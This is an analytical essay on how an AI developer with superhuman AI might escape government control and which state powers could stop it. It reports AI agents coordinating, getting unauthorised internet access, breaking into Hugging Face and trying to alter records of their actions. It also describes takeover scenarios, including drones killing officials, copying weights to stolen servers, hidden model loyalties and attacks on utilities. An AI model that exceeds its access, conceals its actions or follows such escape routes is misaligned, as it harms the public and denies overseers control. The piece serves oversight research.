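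In the report's most dramatic scenario about a company, a developer automates its research, attracts trillions of dollars and spends the money on factories staffed by versatile robots. When officials decide that it has become a monopoly and try to split it up, its chief executive has the robots build tiny drones that kill or disable key officials. By then the company no longer needs much from its host government, so the short run has ended. The government could still have used its powers over land, electricity and money while the company was building its first factories.

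### Escape velocity

The essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that an actor escapes control if it reaches a self-sustaining level of power before the actors it threatens can recognise the danger, combine and respond. The essay starts from a public discussion between the investor Gavin Baker and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Sholto Douglas about whether one company could come to dominate the economy.

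The essay cites Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, which all expanded faster than their opponents could coordinate and lost after their expansion slowed. Even the United States and the Soviet Union eventually fought on the same side. The essay argues that a ten-year transition to superhuman AI would leave time for a similar coalition, while a very fast one might not. It identifies early signs of resistance to Anthropic in a price war started by Meta, other large AI companies' support for open models, and Anthropic's disputes with the American government.

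Commenters add that copies of one AI might coordinate much better than people do, which would remove one of the usual limits on an organisation's size. One of them doubts that any human would be left in control after a fast transition, but thinks that if humans were, the developer would be more likely to have control than the government.

The analogy to Napoleon is weak for a company on its host's soil. Napoleon had his own army and territory, and his enemies had to agree on a plan and march there. A frontier developer's host government already controls the territory and needs no foreign allies. Governor Abbott paused grid connections in Texas with just a letter. The company's best hope is disagreement inside the government, which is common but easier to overcome than rivalry between great powers.

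The essay suggests tracking annual recurring revenue to see whether a company is approaching escape velocity. Revenue is a poor measure of independence because banks can freeze the money. A better measure would be how much compute the company could keep running if its host government turned against it. For a company that rents almost all its machines from American firms, that amount is probably very small.

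### Breaking into computers

A company does not have to build or rent compute if its AI can steal some. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of them, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the same attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about well-guarded systems. Stronger models have appeared since.

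AI agents have also entered real systems without authorisation. Chan and colleagues summarise a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had assigned to separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated, got unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI model host Hugging Face, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests.

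Nobody ordered these break-ins, so they show what such systems can do but not what a company would choose to do. The attack on Hugging Face also took time to trace. It ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's August report. If a developer takes a week to recognise an attack by its own systems, outside officials could easily take longer.

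A company could keep its model running on a few stolen servers. Two terabytes of weights would fit in the memory of 15 of Nvidia's H200 chips, so two ordinary eight-chip servers could run one copy. A government could probably never be sure it had found every such copy. But frontier research takes hundreds of thousands of chips, and most owners would notice the loss of that many. A company reduced to stolen servers would therefore lose most of its ability to improve its model.

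AI could also attack the systems that carry out orders, such as a bank's payment software or a utility's remote controls. This would delay the orders, though probably not by much where a person can do the same job by hand, since a crew can drive to a substation in an hour or two. An attack on a utility would be a serious crime and would give the government evidence and public support it might otherwise lack.

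### If a company refuses to stop

In a hypothetical case, an American developer with superhuman AI is already improving its models ten times as fast as the industry does today. The government learns of this and asks a court to stop it. A judge issues a temporary restraining order against all training and automated research, but the company refuses to stop.

The table shows when each power would take effect, what the company would need to withstand it, and how much progress its AI would make in the meantime if nobody managed to stop the machines.

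| Time since the order | Powers that take effect | What the company would need | AI progress, measured at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Hosts shut down rented machines; carriers unplug cables; banks freeze accounts | Weights and enough chips already out of reach, or a judge who suspends the order | 5 days |
| 3 days | Backup diesel runs out after a power cut; the judge holds a contempt hearing; police can arrest executives | Its own fuel supply, and AI that runs without human approval | 1 month |
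| 4 weeks | Staff miss their pay; unpaid suppliers stop work; marshals may enter the site | Staff and suppliers who work on credit, and a site that officials cannot enter | 9 months |
| 6 months | Rivals pull ahead in chips; visas expire; Congress may pass a takeover law | Software gains that outweigh the missing chips, or a government that gives up | 5 years |

In the first hours, the outcome depends almost entirely on the hosts, which would risk contempt of court if they left the machines on. It is less clear whether a utility would run the same risk by continuing to supply power, and the Treasury could freeze the company's accounts only if it found a foreign interest. The company's AI could write an excellent appeal in minutes, but the judges would still take as long as usual to read it. Even with superhuman AI, the company could not build a new data center in five days, so it would need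 to have its escape ready before Monday. The government could fail if the hosts waited for their lawyers, or if an appeals court quickly suspended the order.

A company that owned its buildings and generated its own electricity would be in much better shape on the third day. It would not depend on a host, and its gas would keep flowing until a court or regulator ordered the pipeline company to stop. Arrests might not interrupt research that needed no daily approval. Officials would have to cut off the gas or enter the site, and they would need engineers who could shut the site down without causing a fire. The company would have to stop both the pipeline company and the marshals, mainly by persuasion. The experiments on persuasion give little reason to think that AI could persuade enough of these people in three days.

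After four weeks the company would be short of money and people. Chip failures alone would not force it to stop, since at a failure rate of 8% a year only about 0.6% of chips would break in that time. But the cooling, power equipment and network links also need technicians. By then the AI would have made nine months' worth of progress, perhaps enough to do many of the staff's former tasks, but it could not yet make spare parts. If the government had not cut power or connections by then, it would probably be because officials were divided or had decided not to act, and more time might not help them.

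Over six months, the powers that only slow a company's growth would become much weaker. A company cut off from new chips has to improve its software nearly eightfold a year to keep up with a rival that is still buying them. If its software improved at ten times today's pace, it would gain far more than that. Stopping its deliveries or refusing its permits would then do little to hold it back, unless experiments on larger amounts of compute turned out to be essential.

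The company could do much of its preparation before the government acts, so how early officials notice matters more than how quickly they issue an order. Officials can see orders for gas turbines, large payments abroad and contracts for foreign data centers. They are much less likely to notice a copy of the weights on a foreign server, a hidden loyalty in a model that a ministry has bought, or a research program that already runs without people.

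Chan and colleagues propose several ways to shorten the time to notice. Companies would report how much of their research AI does and how fast it improves their algorithms. Outside auditors could work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in large American banks. Governments could also agree in advance with data center operators on how to pause particular workloads. They could require the most advanced research systems to run on isolated networks, which would make the weights harder to copy out. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except a favoured one.
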